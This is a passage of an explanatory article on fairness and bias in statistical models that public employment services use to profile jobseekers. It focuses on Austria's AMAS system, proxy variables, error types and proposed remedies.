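# Fairness, bias and harm to jobseekers in machine-learning models for employment policy

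## How employment services use predictions about jobseekers

Public employment services in several countries use statistical models, including machine-learning models, to predict which jobseekers will stay out of work for a long time. They use the predictions to help decide who sees an adviser first, who gets a training place and who has to search alone. The models are trained on records of earlier jobseekers, in which women, migrants, older people and people with disabilities often had a harder time finding work. As a result, the predictions differ between groups, and the errors can differ too. Researchers, officials and campaigners disagree about when these differences are unfair and what would make a model fair.

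A public employment service is the state agency that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them find work. Some of this help is cheap, such as a list of vacancies or advice from a caseworker. Labour-market programmes cost more. They include training, job-search courses, subsidies to employers who hire a jobseeker, and temporary jobs in non-profit firms. In Austria in 2020, the cost per participant was about €1,100 for course fees, €4,450 for a wage subsidy and €9,200 for a place in a non-profit employment project (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022, *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*).

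Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), counted 921,072 different people affected by unemployment during 2025, with an average of 317,540 on its books at any one time (AMS, 2026). Giving 317,540 people one wage subsidy each would cost about €1.4 billion at 2020 rates. Leidl-Krapfenbauer and Neumann (2026), writing for Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, complain in *Angespannte Situation erfordert Investitionen in die Arbeitsmarktpolitik* that the budget is shrinking. A service in this position rations its programmes whether or not it uses a predictive model.

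### Profiling, targeting and matching

Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, distinguish three uses of prediction. Profiling sorts jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment so that caseworkers can start early with those at high risk. Most services define long-term unemployment as more than twelve months without work. Targeting selects the programme that would help a particular jobseeker most. Matching pairs jobseekers with vacancies by predicting how likely each pairing is to succeed.

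Profiling and targeting are easy to confuse because services mostly profile people to decide who gets a programme, but they require different estimates. Profiling requires only each person's risk of staying unemployed. Targeting requires estimates of the person's prospects with and without the programme, and the difference between them is the treatment effect. Suppose a course would reduce a 58-year-old welder's risk from 80% to 78% and a clerk's from 50% to 35%. A service that ranks people by risk would send the welder on the course, while one that ranks them by treatment effect would send the clerk.

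Targeting has a poor record. Canada, the United States and Switzerland each built a targeting system and later dropped it, and Germany kept its own only to evaluate programmes. Körtner and Bonoli attribute some of the problems to the predictions. The Canadian models often recommended the same programme for most clients, and recommendations varied widely between models. To have enough data, developers also had to group programmes into categories such as "computer training", so caseworkers could not tell from a recommendation which course to book.

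Matching jobseekers to vacancies is rarer still inside public services, perhaps because private job sites did it first. The Flemish service in Belgium worked with a company on a deep-learning tool that links words in jobseekers' profiles to words in job adverts. In France, a large trial of an online adviser, Bob Emploi, found no effect on re-employment. Some newer tools help with vacancies without predicting anything about the jobseeker. The January 2026 list of AI applications from Germany's Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026) includes one that copies details from job adverts into the agency's placement software, where staff check them.

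### Caseworkers, rules and statistical models

Most of the experience is with profiling, which a service can do without a statistical model. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a survey for the OECD, describes three methods. In Germany, caseworkers sorted people into "easy" and "hard-to-integrate" after an interview of about an hour. Until October 2018, Flanders used a fixed rule, under which it aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. A young jobseeker was therefore more likely to get a caseworker's support than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, although the older person was less likely to find a job. The rule reflected political priorities as much as need. The third method, statistical profiling, replaces the interview or the rule with a model's prediction.

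Many services combine the methods. The Dutch service invited people with low scores to an early interview, but a rule guaranteed everyone an interview within six months.

Statistical profiling began in the United States. In 1993 the federal government required states to identify the benefit claimants most likely to use up their entitlement and refer them to compulsory re-employment services. States ranked claimants by predicted probability and filled the available places from the top. Australia followed in 1998, when it handed its employment services to outside providers. Its Job Seeker Classification Instrument combines existing records with a questionnaire of 18 to 49 questions, and the score determined both the jobseeker's level of service and the provider's payment.

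More European employment services adopted statistical predictions after the financial crisis, when more people needed help and budgets were tight. Desiere and colleagues listed eleven countries that were using or testing a statistical system as of February 2019: Australia, Austria, Belgium (Flanders only), Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States. Most used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a person's characteristics into a probability. Flanders used a random forest, a machine-learning method that pools many decision trees, with hundreds of variables, including the jobseeker's clicks on the service's website. The Flemish system predicted whether a person would be unemployed for more than six months, while those in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands used a threshold of twelve months. New Zealand's system predicted the lifetime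 cost of a person's income support.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flemish model as still in use, but Austria's data protection authority stopped the Austrian one in August 2020, before its planned national launch. A federal court found in September 2025 that the Austrian system complied with data protection law (Eurofound, 2025), but the head of the AMS has ruled out reviving it, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The Austrian system is still useful to study because its developers published the predictors, tests and cut-offs, whereas the Australian government chose not to publish its model.

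### From past records to a decision: the Austrian system

The Austrian system is the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), which the press called the AMS algorithm. Synthesis Forschung, a research firm in Vienna, developed it for the employment service. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method.

Developers build these models from past records. Austria's employment service handles about 1.2 million cases a year, where a case is one spell of registration. For the 2018 version of its model, the developers used cases from 2015 and 2016 because they needed to know how each one had turned out. Every model of this kind therefore reflects the labour market of some years earlier.

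Next the developers need an outcome to predict, and here they and the service agreed on two tests of success:

- The short-term test asks whether the person has at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.
- The long-term test asks for at least 180 days of such work within 24 months.

AMAS predicts success in finding work. Most other systems produce a risk score, the predicted probability of long-term unemployment, so a high AMAS score corresponds to a low risk score in those systems.

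The predictors are the facts about a person that go into the prediction. Eppel and colleagues list thirteen, all in coarse categories.

| Predictor | Categories |
|---|---|
| Gender | male; female |
| Age | under 30; 30 to 49; 50 and over |
| Citizenship | Austria; other EU; outside the EU |
| Education | compulsory school at most; apprenticeship or vocational school; upper secondary diploma or higher |
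| Health impairment | no; yes |
| Care duties | no; yes (for women only) |
| Occupation | production; services |
| Work in the past four years | at least 75% of days; less |
| Earlier cases | in none, one, two, or at least three of the past four years |
| Length of earlier cases | none over about six months; at least one |
| Earlier programmes | none; support; training; subsidised work |
| Regional labour market | five types, by ease of finding work |
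| Length of current case | twelve stages, from the first day to 48 months |

These categories allow 81,000 combinations, excluding the length of the current case. To score a new jobseeker, AMAS took the share of past jobseekers with the same combination who had passed the test and used it as the new jobseeker's chance of passing. Many combinations had too few past cases for this. Roughly 7,700 had more than ten, according to *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of training slides for the service's staff (Marte-Huainigg, 2020). When a combination had too few cases, Synthesis dropped one characteristic after another until the group was big enough.

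The calculation also ran separately for each combination of the two tests, the twelve stages of a case, and four populations: people with complete insurance records, young people entering work, recent immigrants, and others with gaps in their records. That makes 96 models (2 × 12 × 4).

Holl and colleagues present the method as a logistic regression, but Eppel and colleagues say the regression served only to illustrate how much each characteristic mattered. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each of a person's characteristics and converts the sum *x* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The published example estimates the chance of meeting the short-term test at the start of a case. Its reference person is an Austrian man under 30 with compulsory schooling, a service occupation, steady work over the past four years, no earlier cases, no health impairment and a home in the most favourable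 type of region. His sum is 0.10, so his chance is 52%. A completed apprenticeship adds 0.28 and raises his chance to 59%. Being female subtracts 0.14, so a woman who is otherwise identical has a 49% chance. Being 50 or over subtracts 0.70, so a man of that age who is otherwise identical to the reference person has a 35% chance.

Having had a case in at least three of the past four years adds 1.98, the largest weight in the formula. A likely reason is that seasonal workers lose and regain a job every year.

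People who scored above 66% on the short-term test went into group A, the group with high chances. Those who scored below 25% on the long-term test went into group C, and everyone else went into group B. One of Marte-Huainigg's examples is a 42-year-old electrical technician in Salzburg who had been registered for at least nine months. He scored 25% on the short-term test, too low for group A, and 36% on the long-term test, above the cut-off for group C, so he went into group B.

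A jobseeker could drop to a lower group simply because time passed. Among people with complete records, Holl and colleagues found that 4% of cases were below the group C cut-off on the first day, 45% after a year and 65% after two years. 39% of men and 21% of women started above the group A cut-off.

Setting a cut-off means choosing which errors to accept, and accounts differ on how the cut-offs were chosen. Holl and colleagues describe a statistical procedure that gives equal weight to correct predictions of success and of failure. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) cites a later statement by the employment service that it had set the cut-offs so that doubtful cases would fall into group B, where they would keep full support.

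The last step is deciding what help each group gets. Group B was to get the most, with frequent caseworker contact and access to practically all programmes. The service expected people in group A to find work anyway, so it planned to offer them help with job search and some training at a future workplace, but no wage subsidies or ordinary vocational courses. For group C, it planned to replace general access to expensive courses and subsidised jobs with a new and cheaper option, voluntary counselling by outside organisations. It believed that the existing programmes did too little for people with poor prospects to justify their price. Eppel and colleagues note that this emphasis on the middle group was unusual, since other countries mostly use profiling as an early warning and give more help to people at high risk.

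Several rules overrode the scores. Anyone with a firm job offer went into group A, and nobody under 25 could be placed in group C. Priority groups, such as people over 50 and people with a recognised disability, stayed eligible for programmes whatever their score. In the leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), the social affairs ministry promised that the caseworker would always decide the group. But according to the training slides, caseworkers could change a classification and give their reasons unless one of the service's own rules had produced it or a separate review of the person's prospects had led to a different result.

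### False alarms, missed cases and who pays for them

Some predictions will be wrong wherever a service sets its cut-off. In an imaginary group of 100 jobseekers, 30 will stay unemployed for more than a year, and a model flags 40 as high risk.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unemployed for over a year | 20 | 10 (missed cases) | 30 |
| Find work sooner | 20 (false alarms) | 50 | 70 |
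| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 jobseekers as high risk. Of those 40, 20 stay unemployed and 20 find work soon. The 20 who find work soon are false alarms. Of the 60 people without a flag, 10 stay unemployed, and these are missed cases. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, 70 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged people who stay unemployed, 20 out of 40, or 50%. Recall is the share of the long-term unemployed whom the model flags, 20 out of 30, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of people who find work soon whom the model flags, 20 out of 70, or 29%.

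Accuracy alone can mislead. A model that flagged nobody would also be right about 70 of these 100 people, but it would miss all 30 who needed help. A stricter cut-off can raise accuracy while missing more of the people who need help. If the service flags only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 13 of them stay unemployed, precision rises to 65% and accuracy to 76%, but recall drops to 43% because the service misses 17 of the 30.

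Published figures should be interpreted carefully for the same reason. Holl and colleagues report hit rates of 80 to 85% for all fully documented cases at the start of a spell of unemployment. These rates measure precision, calculated separately for people above the group A cut-off and people below the group C cut-off. They exclude group B, the largest of the three groups. Desiere and colleagues nevertheless list the same range in a column headed "accuracy".

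The meaning of "false positive" depends on which outcome a study defines as positive. Achterhold and colleagues use re-employment as the positive outcome, so a false positive in their study is a jobseeker whose long-term unemployment the model failed to predict. Where long-term unemployment is the positive outcome, the term refers to a jobseeker wrongly predicted to become long-term unemployed.

Who an error harms depends on what happens to the people a model flags. In Flanders, caseworkers contact people at high risk sooner. When a flag leads to help in this way, a false alarm costs the service money because it supports somebody who would have managed alone. If places are limited, another jobseeker also loses a place. A missed case mainly harms the person who needed support and did not get it. Achterhold and colleagues likewise distinguish the service's interest in wasting few places from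 jobseekers' interest in having few people overlooked.

When a flag leads to less help, the jobseeker bears the loss from a false alarm, and the service bears the expense of a missed case. This happened at the lower end of AMAS, between groups B and C. A jobseeker placed in group C who would in fact have found work was a false alarm, and lost general access to courses and wage subsidies because of the mistaken forecast. A jobseeker with poor prospects who was placed in group B was a missed case, and kept that access at the service's expense. At the upper end of AMAS, as is usual, the jobseeker bore the loss from a missed case, because someone the model wrongly placed in group A went without help.

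When a high score leads to closer monitoring of a person's job search or a benefit fraud investigation, a false alarm harms the jobseeker, as it does at the lower end of AMAS. The jobseeker has to answer questions and may lose income, while someone the model misses escapes scrutiny. Some flags bring both help and obligation, as with the compulsory services in the United States, so it is hard to say in general whether a false alarm helps or harms the jobseeker. The effect of a higher false-alarm rate among migrants therefore depends on what the flag leads to. In Flanders it would mean earlier calls from a caseworker, while at the group C boundary in Austria it would have meant fewer training courses.

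## How past records and proxy variables make predictions unfair

A profiling model reproduces the patterns in past records, whatever caused them. The records may show that women or migrants took longer to find work because employers turned them down, they got less help or the register recorded their cases badly. In each case, the model predicts that similar people will take longer. Leaving gender and origin out of the model does not solve the problem, because other predictors carry some of the same information.

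### Bias in the recorded outcomes

Suppose two electricians with the same training and experience lose their jobs on the same day. Employers soon invite one to interviews but ignore most applications from the other, who has a Turkish surname. The first finds work after four months and the second after thirteen. The register records one short spell and one long-term spell of unemployment, but not the reason for the difference. A model built from many such cases gives people of Turkish origin a higher risk score for long-term unemployment. The score may well be accurate if employers keep discriminating, but it partly measures employers' behaviour.

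*Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) cites a large body of research showing that discrimination lowers minority jobseekers' chances of finding work. It also describes a study of 989 benefit claimants in Minnesota in 2000, which influenced the Dutch employment service's model. Claimants had less success in finding work if they were non-white, were women with children under 18, or had spent more than five years with their last employer. Long service might predict difficulty finding work because skills go out of date, and being non-white might do so because employers discriminate, but a prediction formula includes both simply as weights.

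Discrimination affects the predictors as well as the outcome. People whom employers often reject build up longer gaps in their work history. AMAS used the days worked in the past four years and the number and length of earlier cases, so a rejection could still lower someone's score years later. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) describes the same problem in American criminal justice. If police arrest Black people more readily, a model that uses prior arrests carries that bias into its predictions.

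The recorded outcome also depends on the help a person received. If a training course shortens unemployment and one group attends it less often, that group stays unemployed for longer, and the model predicts a higher risk for it. Kasztan Flechner, Wood and Neels (2026), in *Enrolment of Second-Generation Migrant Jobseekers in Training Programmes and Internships*, found such a difference in attendance in Flanders. They linked employment service and social security records for 9,485 people who were born in Belgium and had at least one spell of unemployment between 2006 and 2016. For each month of unemployment, they estimated the chance of starting an internship or a course for a particular occupation, and compared people without a migration background with people who had at least one parent of foreign nationality.

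After a year of unemployment, the share of women who had started a course was 11.8 percentage points lower among those of non-European origin than among those without a migration background. Among men, the gap was 9.2 points. The gap for internships was about 3.5 points for women and 4.9 for men, and it changed little over the period of unemployment. People of Southern European origin had rates much closer to those of people without a migration background.

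Kasztan Flechner and colleagues tested three explanations. Education, knowledge of Dutch and recent work accounted for only a small part of the gaps, and willingness to work shifts, nights or weekends accounted for almost none. On average, caseworkers gave the migrant groups more help with job search and referred them to more interviews, and without this the gap in courses would have been slightly wider. Most of the difference remains unexplained. The researchers had no data on informal work or discrimination by employers, either of which could account for some of it.

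They did not study a profiling model, and the effect on such a model may be small. If a course cut each participant's risk of long-term unemployment by 10 percentage points, an enrolment gap of 11.8 points would raise the group's average risk by about 1.2 points.

Help such as training can also make people look harder to place than they are. AMAS's test required 90 days of work within seven months, so a jobseeker who spent the first six months on a course could not pass it, even if they started a job as soon as the course ended. If caseworkers sent many women returning from parental leave on long courses, the records would show that few of them found work quickly.

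Past bias can lead a model to favour the group that suffered it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses data that exist only for people whom a biased decision-maker selected, and uses police stops in New York for a simulation. If officers stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, fewer of those stops uncover an offence, so a model trained on the stops can favour Black pedestrians. A targeting model could have the same problem because course results exist only for people who attended. If caseworkers sent migrants on the course only when they were exceptionally well qualified, the model would overestimate how well other migrants would do. This problem is less likely in profiling because the register has an outcome for everyone on it.

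The choice of outcome can also make predictions unfair. A service that measures how long people stay on the register counts finding a job the same as falling ill, retiring, moving abroad or giving up looking. Suppose a mother who cannot find childcare cancels her registration after five months. A model that predicts registration beyond six months counts this as a quick exit and gives similar mothers a lower risk score, so caseworkers may call them later. AMAS counted days of work, so it would have recorded the same woman as a failure and lowered similar mothers' predicted chances of finding work.

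American states predict whether claimants will use up their benefits, and the prediction can change the outcome. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*, studied claimants assigned at random to compulsory services or to a comparison group. Most of the effect of being assigned to services came from people who left benefits early. Their claims are recorded as short, so a state that retrains its model on them will underestimate how long similar people would claim if they were not required to attend services.

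### Short histories and old data

A model also makes worse predictions for people it has little information about. Most combinations of characteristics in AMAS had very few past cases, and estimates from small groups are unreliable. Suppose the people in one group have a 35% chance of finding work, and the service restricts expensive programmes for anyone whose predicted chance is below 25%. With only ten past cases, there is a 26% probability that two or fewer found work, which would put the whole group below the cut-off by bad luck. With 200 past cases, the probability of such an error is about one in a thousand.

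Merging small groups makes the estimates steadier but hides differences between their members. AMAS had a single category for citizens of all countries outside the EU, so a Serbian nurse and a newly arrived Afghan refugee had the same value for that predictor. When the developers dropped further characteristics to find enough cases, people with quite different prospects could end up with the same score.

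Migrants and young people often have short records for reasons unrelated to their ability. Austrian insurance records would show no working days for an engineer who had spent the past four years employed in Kyiv. AMAS partly addressed this problem by using separate models for young people entering work, recent immigrants and others with gaps in their records. The engineer would not be scored by the same model as Austrians who really had been out of work for four years, but her model would still have little data to distinguish her from recent immigrants with no work experience.

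A model trained on benefit claims has no data on the outcomes of people who never claimed. The economists Kuka and Stuart found that Black workers in the United States were 24% less likely than white workers to receive unemployment insurance after leaving a job. If Black workers who claim have better or worse job prospects than those who do not, the model's predictions will be wrong for the non-claimants when they do register.

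Records also go out of date. Frequent retraining shortens the delay but cannot remove it, since developers have to wait two years to learn whether jobseekers met a long-term criterion like AMAS's. Meanwhile, the labour market may change more for some groups than for others. AMAS predicted high chances of employment for people with repeated spells of unemployment, many of them probably seasonal workers. In a winter when hotels stay closed, as Austrian ski hotels did in 2020–21, that prediction is too high for hotel staff but not for builders. Slower changes cause errors too. If a town opens new nurseries, mothers there can take jobs they previously had to refuse, but the model still predicts their chances from the records of mothers who had no childcare.

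### How proxy variables work

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as gender, origin, age or disability. A proxy variable is a permitted predictor that is correlated with a protected attribute. Postcodes can be proxies for origin because minorities often live in the same areas, and part-time work can be a proxy for gender.

In an imaginary labour market, for example, everyone has a basic risk of long-term unemployment of 0.20, or 20%. Having last worked part-time adds 0.10. Being a woman adds another 0.10, perhaps because employers discriminate. Women make up 80% of part-timers and 30% of full-timers.

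A model that includes gender can recover these numbers from past records. A model without gender can only predict the average risk among part-timers and the average among full-timers:

- Part-timers: 0.20 + 0.10 + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.38
- Full-timers: 0.20 + (0.30 × 0.10) = 0.23

The apparent effect of part-time work has grown from 0.10 to 0.15. The extra 0.05 is the effect of being a woman, 0.10, multiplied by the difference in the share of women between part-timers and full-timers, 0.50. In Yang and Dobbie's general formula, when developers leave out a protected attribute, the weight on a correlated predictor becomes β₂ + β₃α, where β₂ is the predictor's own effect, β₃ is the effect of the protected attribute, and α measures how strongly the two are related.

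The model now overestimates some people's risk and underestimates others'. A man who worked part-time has a true risk of 0.30 but a score of 0.38, because most part-timers are women. A woman who worked full-time also has a true risk of 0.30, but her score is 0.23. If the service offers early help to everyone with a score of at least 0.30, it will offer help to the man but not to the woman. Real models have many predictors that, like part-time work, differ between groups. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) found gaps between groups even in models that left out gender and nationality.

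A service could also remove the proxies, but it might have little left to predict with, because schooling, occupation, region and work history can all differ by gender or origin. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight models used in American criminal justice and found that all eight left out race, but only three left out some of its proxies, such as education or neighbourhood. Even these three kept information about the current offence or criminal record, which is probably correlated with race too.

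### Scoring everyone at the average

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to keep the useful part of a proxy variable. Developers first fit the model with every predictor, including the protected attribute. In the example, part-time work and gender then each get a separate weight of 0.10. When the developers score jobseekers, they replace each person's gender with the average across everyone.

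If there are equal numbers of part-timers and full-timers, 55% of jobseekers are women. Everyone, man or woman, therefore gets 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 for gender. A part-timer's score is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.055 = 0.355, and a full-timer's is 0.20 + 0.055 = 0.255. The difference is back to 0.10.

| Jobseeker | True risk | Score without gender | Score with gender averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, part-time | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.355 |
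| Man, part-time | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.355 |
| Woman, full-time | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.255 |
| Man, full-time | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.255 |

Averaging over gender removes the proxy effect but leaves part of the gap between women and men. In the example, women's average risk is 15 percentage points above men's. The gap in average scores is 8 points when the model leaves gender out and 5 points when it averages over gender. Those 5 points remain because more women than men work part-time, and part-time work raises risk for both.

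The method also makes the scores somewhat less accurate. In the example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference between score and true risk) is 4.3 percentage points for the model without gender and 5.0 points with gender averaged. Removing part-time work as well as gender would give everyone the same score, 0.305, and raise the error to 8.6 points. Pope and Sydnor defend their method with this last kind of comparison, arguing that it preserves accuracy better than banning every contentious predictor.

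Van Landeghem and colleagues tested the method on data from the American system that refers benefit claimants to compulsory services. The share of Black claimants in the high-risk group fell from 22% to 16%, and the model lost some predictive power. Black claimants might not be better off as a result. Fewer would have to attend compulsory sessions, but fewer would also get help from them. If their higher risk came from employers' discrimination, the method would lower their scores without making it any easier for them to find a job.

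Averaging a protected attribute does not correct the other predictors. If employers' rejections have left a migrant with a two-year gap in her work history, the gap still counts against her. Yang and Dobbie's second method deals with part of this problem by fitting the model only on white people and then applying it to everyone, so bias in the records of Black people cannot affect the weights. An employment service could fit its model only on people without a migration background. The migrant's gap would then count as much as the same gap in a native jobseeker's record, even if discrimination had caused only hers. In tests on New York City pretrial data, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used models.

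The service must also record the attribute it wants to average. If it records people's citizenship but not their parents' origin, it cannot correct for discrimination against second-generation migrants who are citizens. The method may also work badly when groups differ greatly in their other characteristics, a limit that Altenburger and Ho (2019) identify in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, which studies the targeting of food-safety inspections. If the records contain almost no men who worked part-time while caring for children, the model has little data from which to predict how such men would fare. Common machine-learning techniques make this problem worse.

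### Care duties in the Austrian model

AMAS used gender directly as a variable, and it counted care duties only for women. In the developers' published example, care duties subtracted 0.15 from a woman's sum and lowered her predicted chance of meeting the short-term test from 49% to 45%. The prediction for an otherwise identical man with the same duties stayed at 52%.

Such a rule can fit the records well if mothers found work more slowly and fathers did not. But the records do not show why. Mothers may have done most of the caring, nurseries may have closed too early for a full working day, or employers may have assumed that mothers would often be absent. The rule also produces errors for people in less common situations. A father raising small children alone lost no points for his caring duties, while a mother whose partner looked after the children could still lose points.

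A lower score could move a woman with good prospects from group A to group B, where she would get more help, or a woman with poor prospects from group B to group C, where she would get less. Removing the variable would therefore have reduced the help available to some mothers and increased it for others.

Removing the care variable would not have taken care duties out of the prediction either. Many mothers have worked fewer days in the past four years because they were looking after children. Without the care variable, the model would probably have captured some of its effect through the weight on past work, and so applied it to everyone with a similar gap, including men who had been ill.

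### Whether to use protected attributes

Some authorities keep protected attributes out of their models. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process*, the state uses "nondiscriminatory variables", including industry or occupation, to predict which claimants will use up their benefits. Van Landeghem and colleagues report that employment services complying with data protection law have adopted rules against using gender, age and ethnicity. AMAS, however, used gender, age and citizenship.

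The argument for leaving these attributes out is that a public service should not rate someone lower for being a woman or a migrant, even when the prediction is correct on average. Some legal scholars regard classifying people by these attributes as a harm in itself. A rule against using them is also easy to check, because anyone with the list of predictors can see whether gender is on it.

Critics answer that the list does not show what the model does. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article on American law, reports a consensus among researchers that removing race or sex from a model will not prevent discriminatory effects. Removing the information can also make bias harder to detect, because a service that does not know who is a migrant cannot check whether migrants get more false alarms.

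The two sides often have different uses of protected attributes in mind. A service can use a protected attribute to check a finished model, to estimate the weights on other predictors, or to score individuals. Only scoring individuals gives different results to two people who differ only in that attribute. Yang and Dobbie argue that the US constitution should permit using race to estimate the other weights, because this makes it possible to remove the effect of race from the scores. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include a similar requirement among possible remedies for proxy discrimination, suggesting that the law could make firms use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

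The law is less clear about when a proxy variable becomes unacceptable. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), which discusses American employers, proposes comparing models by their total proxy power, meaning how much information their predictors carry about protected attributes. If a model is just as accurate without a variable correlated with sex, the employer has no statistical reason to keep it. The choice is harder with several protected attributes, because the model with the least information about sex may have more about race. The article suggests choosing the model with the lowest average proxy power.

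Scoring individuals by a protected attribute is the most contentious use, but it can direct help to people who face discrimination. In the worked example, a woman who worked full-time gets a score equal to her true risk of 0.30 only if the model uses her gender. If a high score brings an early meeting with a caseworker, leaving gender out may delay her appointment. Van Landeghem and colleagues see fewer ethical problems with inviting more minority jobseekers to an extra opportunity than to compulsory, demanding training. At the boundary between groups B and C in Austria, using gender would have disadvantaged some women, because a lower predicted chance of finding work meant less access to courses.

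## The case for statistical profiling

Supporters of statistical profiling, mostly employment services and labour economists, accept that models can carry over unfairness from past records. They compare the models with other ways of rationing help, such as a caseworker's judgement, a fixed rule or a waiting list. These methods also favour some jobseekers over others, and supporters argue that their mistakes are more common and harder to find.

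### Scarce places and early help

Suppose a service has 300 training places for 1,000 new jobseekers, 400 of whom will become long-term unemployed. If it hands out the places at random, about 180 will go to people who would have found work soon anyway. If it gives them to people flagged by a model, and 60% of those people would become long-term unemployed, the number falls to 120. Economists call spending on people who would have managed alone "deadweight", and Desiere and colleagues argue that accurate profiling reduces it. Profiling also takes less staff time than a long interview with everyone. Ireland introduced its model when unemployment was high, and staff welcomed it as a way to cope with the number of jobseekers. Irish jobseekers aged 25 or over with good predicted chances of finding work had to agree a personal plan only after six months, while those with medium or low chances met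 a caseworker soon after registering.

To help people before they become long-term unemployed, an employment service has to predict who is at risk. If it waits a year, it will know exactly who they are, but it will be too late to prevent their long-term unemployment, and they may already have lost much of their income and suffered in their health. Flanders therefore set out to reach every new jobseeker within six weeks, starting with those at highest risk.

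Supporters also want services to treat similar people alike. Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, saw large differences in how well caseworkers got people into work as a sign that jobseekers were not receiving equal service. It recommended a more uniform and accurate allocation of expensive programmes. According to *En profilfråga*, a report from the country's institute for labour-market evaluation, Sweden had already tried to make registration more uniform in 2012, with profiling as a central part of the reform. But both the report and Riksrevisionen found that caseworkers seldom used the profiling tool.

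A model gives two people with the same recorded characteristics the same score, whoever their caseworker is. An auditor can also change "female" to "male" in a jobseeker's record and rerun the model to see how much the score moves, but nobody can repeat an interview with only the jobseeker's gender changed. For this reason, Van Landeghem and colleagues argue that algorithms are more transparent than human minds, which are prone to unconscious bias.

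This advantage depends on whether outsiders can examine the model. KORA, a Danish research institute that reviewed profiling tools in eight countries in the early 2010s, found public information on accuracy for only two of them. Machine-learning models are also harder to interpret than a short list of weights, even for someone who has the code.

### How accurate the models are

In the OECD comparison by Desiere and colleagues, reported accuracy ranges from just over 60% in Denmark to 86% in Ireland, but the systems predict different outcomes.

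| System | What it predicts | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Enough unsubsidised work within 7 or 24 months | 80–85% | not given |
| Denmark | Unemployment beyond 26 weeks | over 60% | not given |
| Flanders | Unemployment beyond 6 months | 67% | about 0.76 |
| Ireland | Finding work within 12 months | 70–86% | not given |
| Netherlands | Unemployment beyond 12 months | 70% | not given |
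| New Zealand | Costs of income support and case management | not given | 0.63–0.83 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who becomes long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the service sets its cut-off.

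The accuracy figures are a poor basis for ranking models, because the Austrian range covers only people with very high or very low scores, and accuracy also depends on how common long-term unemployment is. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, built models from German records to predict unemployment of more than six months. Their best model was right for 72.3% of people who became unemployed in 2018. But only about 29% of these people stayed unemployed that long, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right for about 71%. The area under the curve for their main model was 0.69, so it did separate people at high and low risk to some extent.

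In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, a Finnish study of the whole population, Kuikka similarly reports that the models were accurate overall because they were right about people in work, but they were wrong about most of the unemployed.

Researchers disagree about how much machine learning adds. Desiere and colleagues cite British and Flemish tests in which the choice of statistical method made little difference. If so, a service could choose a simple model that outsiders can check. In Kunaschk and Lang's data, a random forest scored 0.69 and a plain logistic regression only 0.63, so a German service would have to give up some accuracy to use a simpler model.

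### Models, caseworkers and simple rules

Switzerland tested a model against caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg between 2012 and 2014. Arni and Schiprowski (2015), in *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, analysed about 5,500 unemployment spells from the main phase. Caseworkers estimated how long each person would be out of work, and the model forecast the same duration from existing records and the caseworkers' answers to extra questions. A random half of the model's forecasts appeared on the caseworkers' screens.

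Caseworkers expected people to find work sooner than they did, and predicted too many unemployment spells of 150 to 200 days. The model had the same faults to a lesser degree. In about 60% of cases, its forecast was on the correct side of the caseworker's estimate, longer if the caseworker had guessed too short and shorter if the caseworker had guessed too long. Desiere and colleagues describe this figure as the share of accurate predictions, which overstates the model's accuracy. Arni and Schiprowski themselves judged the model's precision unsatisfactory. One reason for the imprecision was that 90% of the spells used to build the model had not yet ended, so the researchers had to estimate their length.

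Jobseekers whose caseworkers saw the forecast were more likely to take a job within three, six or nine months, at least among those who registered from October 2013 onwards. The forecasts did not change who went on which programme, so better allocation of places cannot explain the effect.

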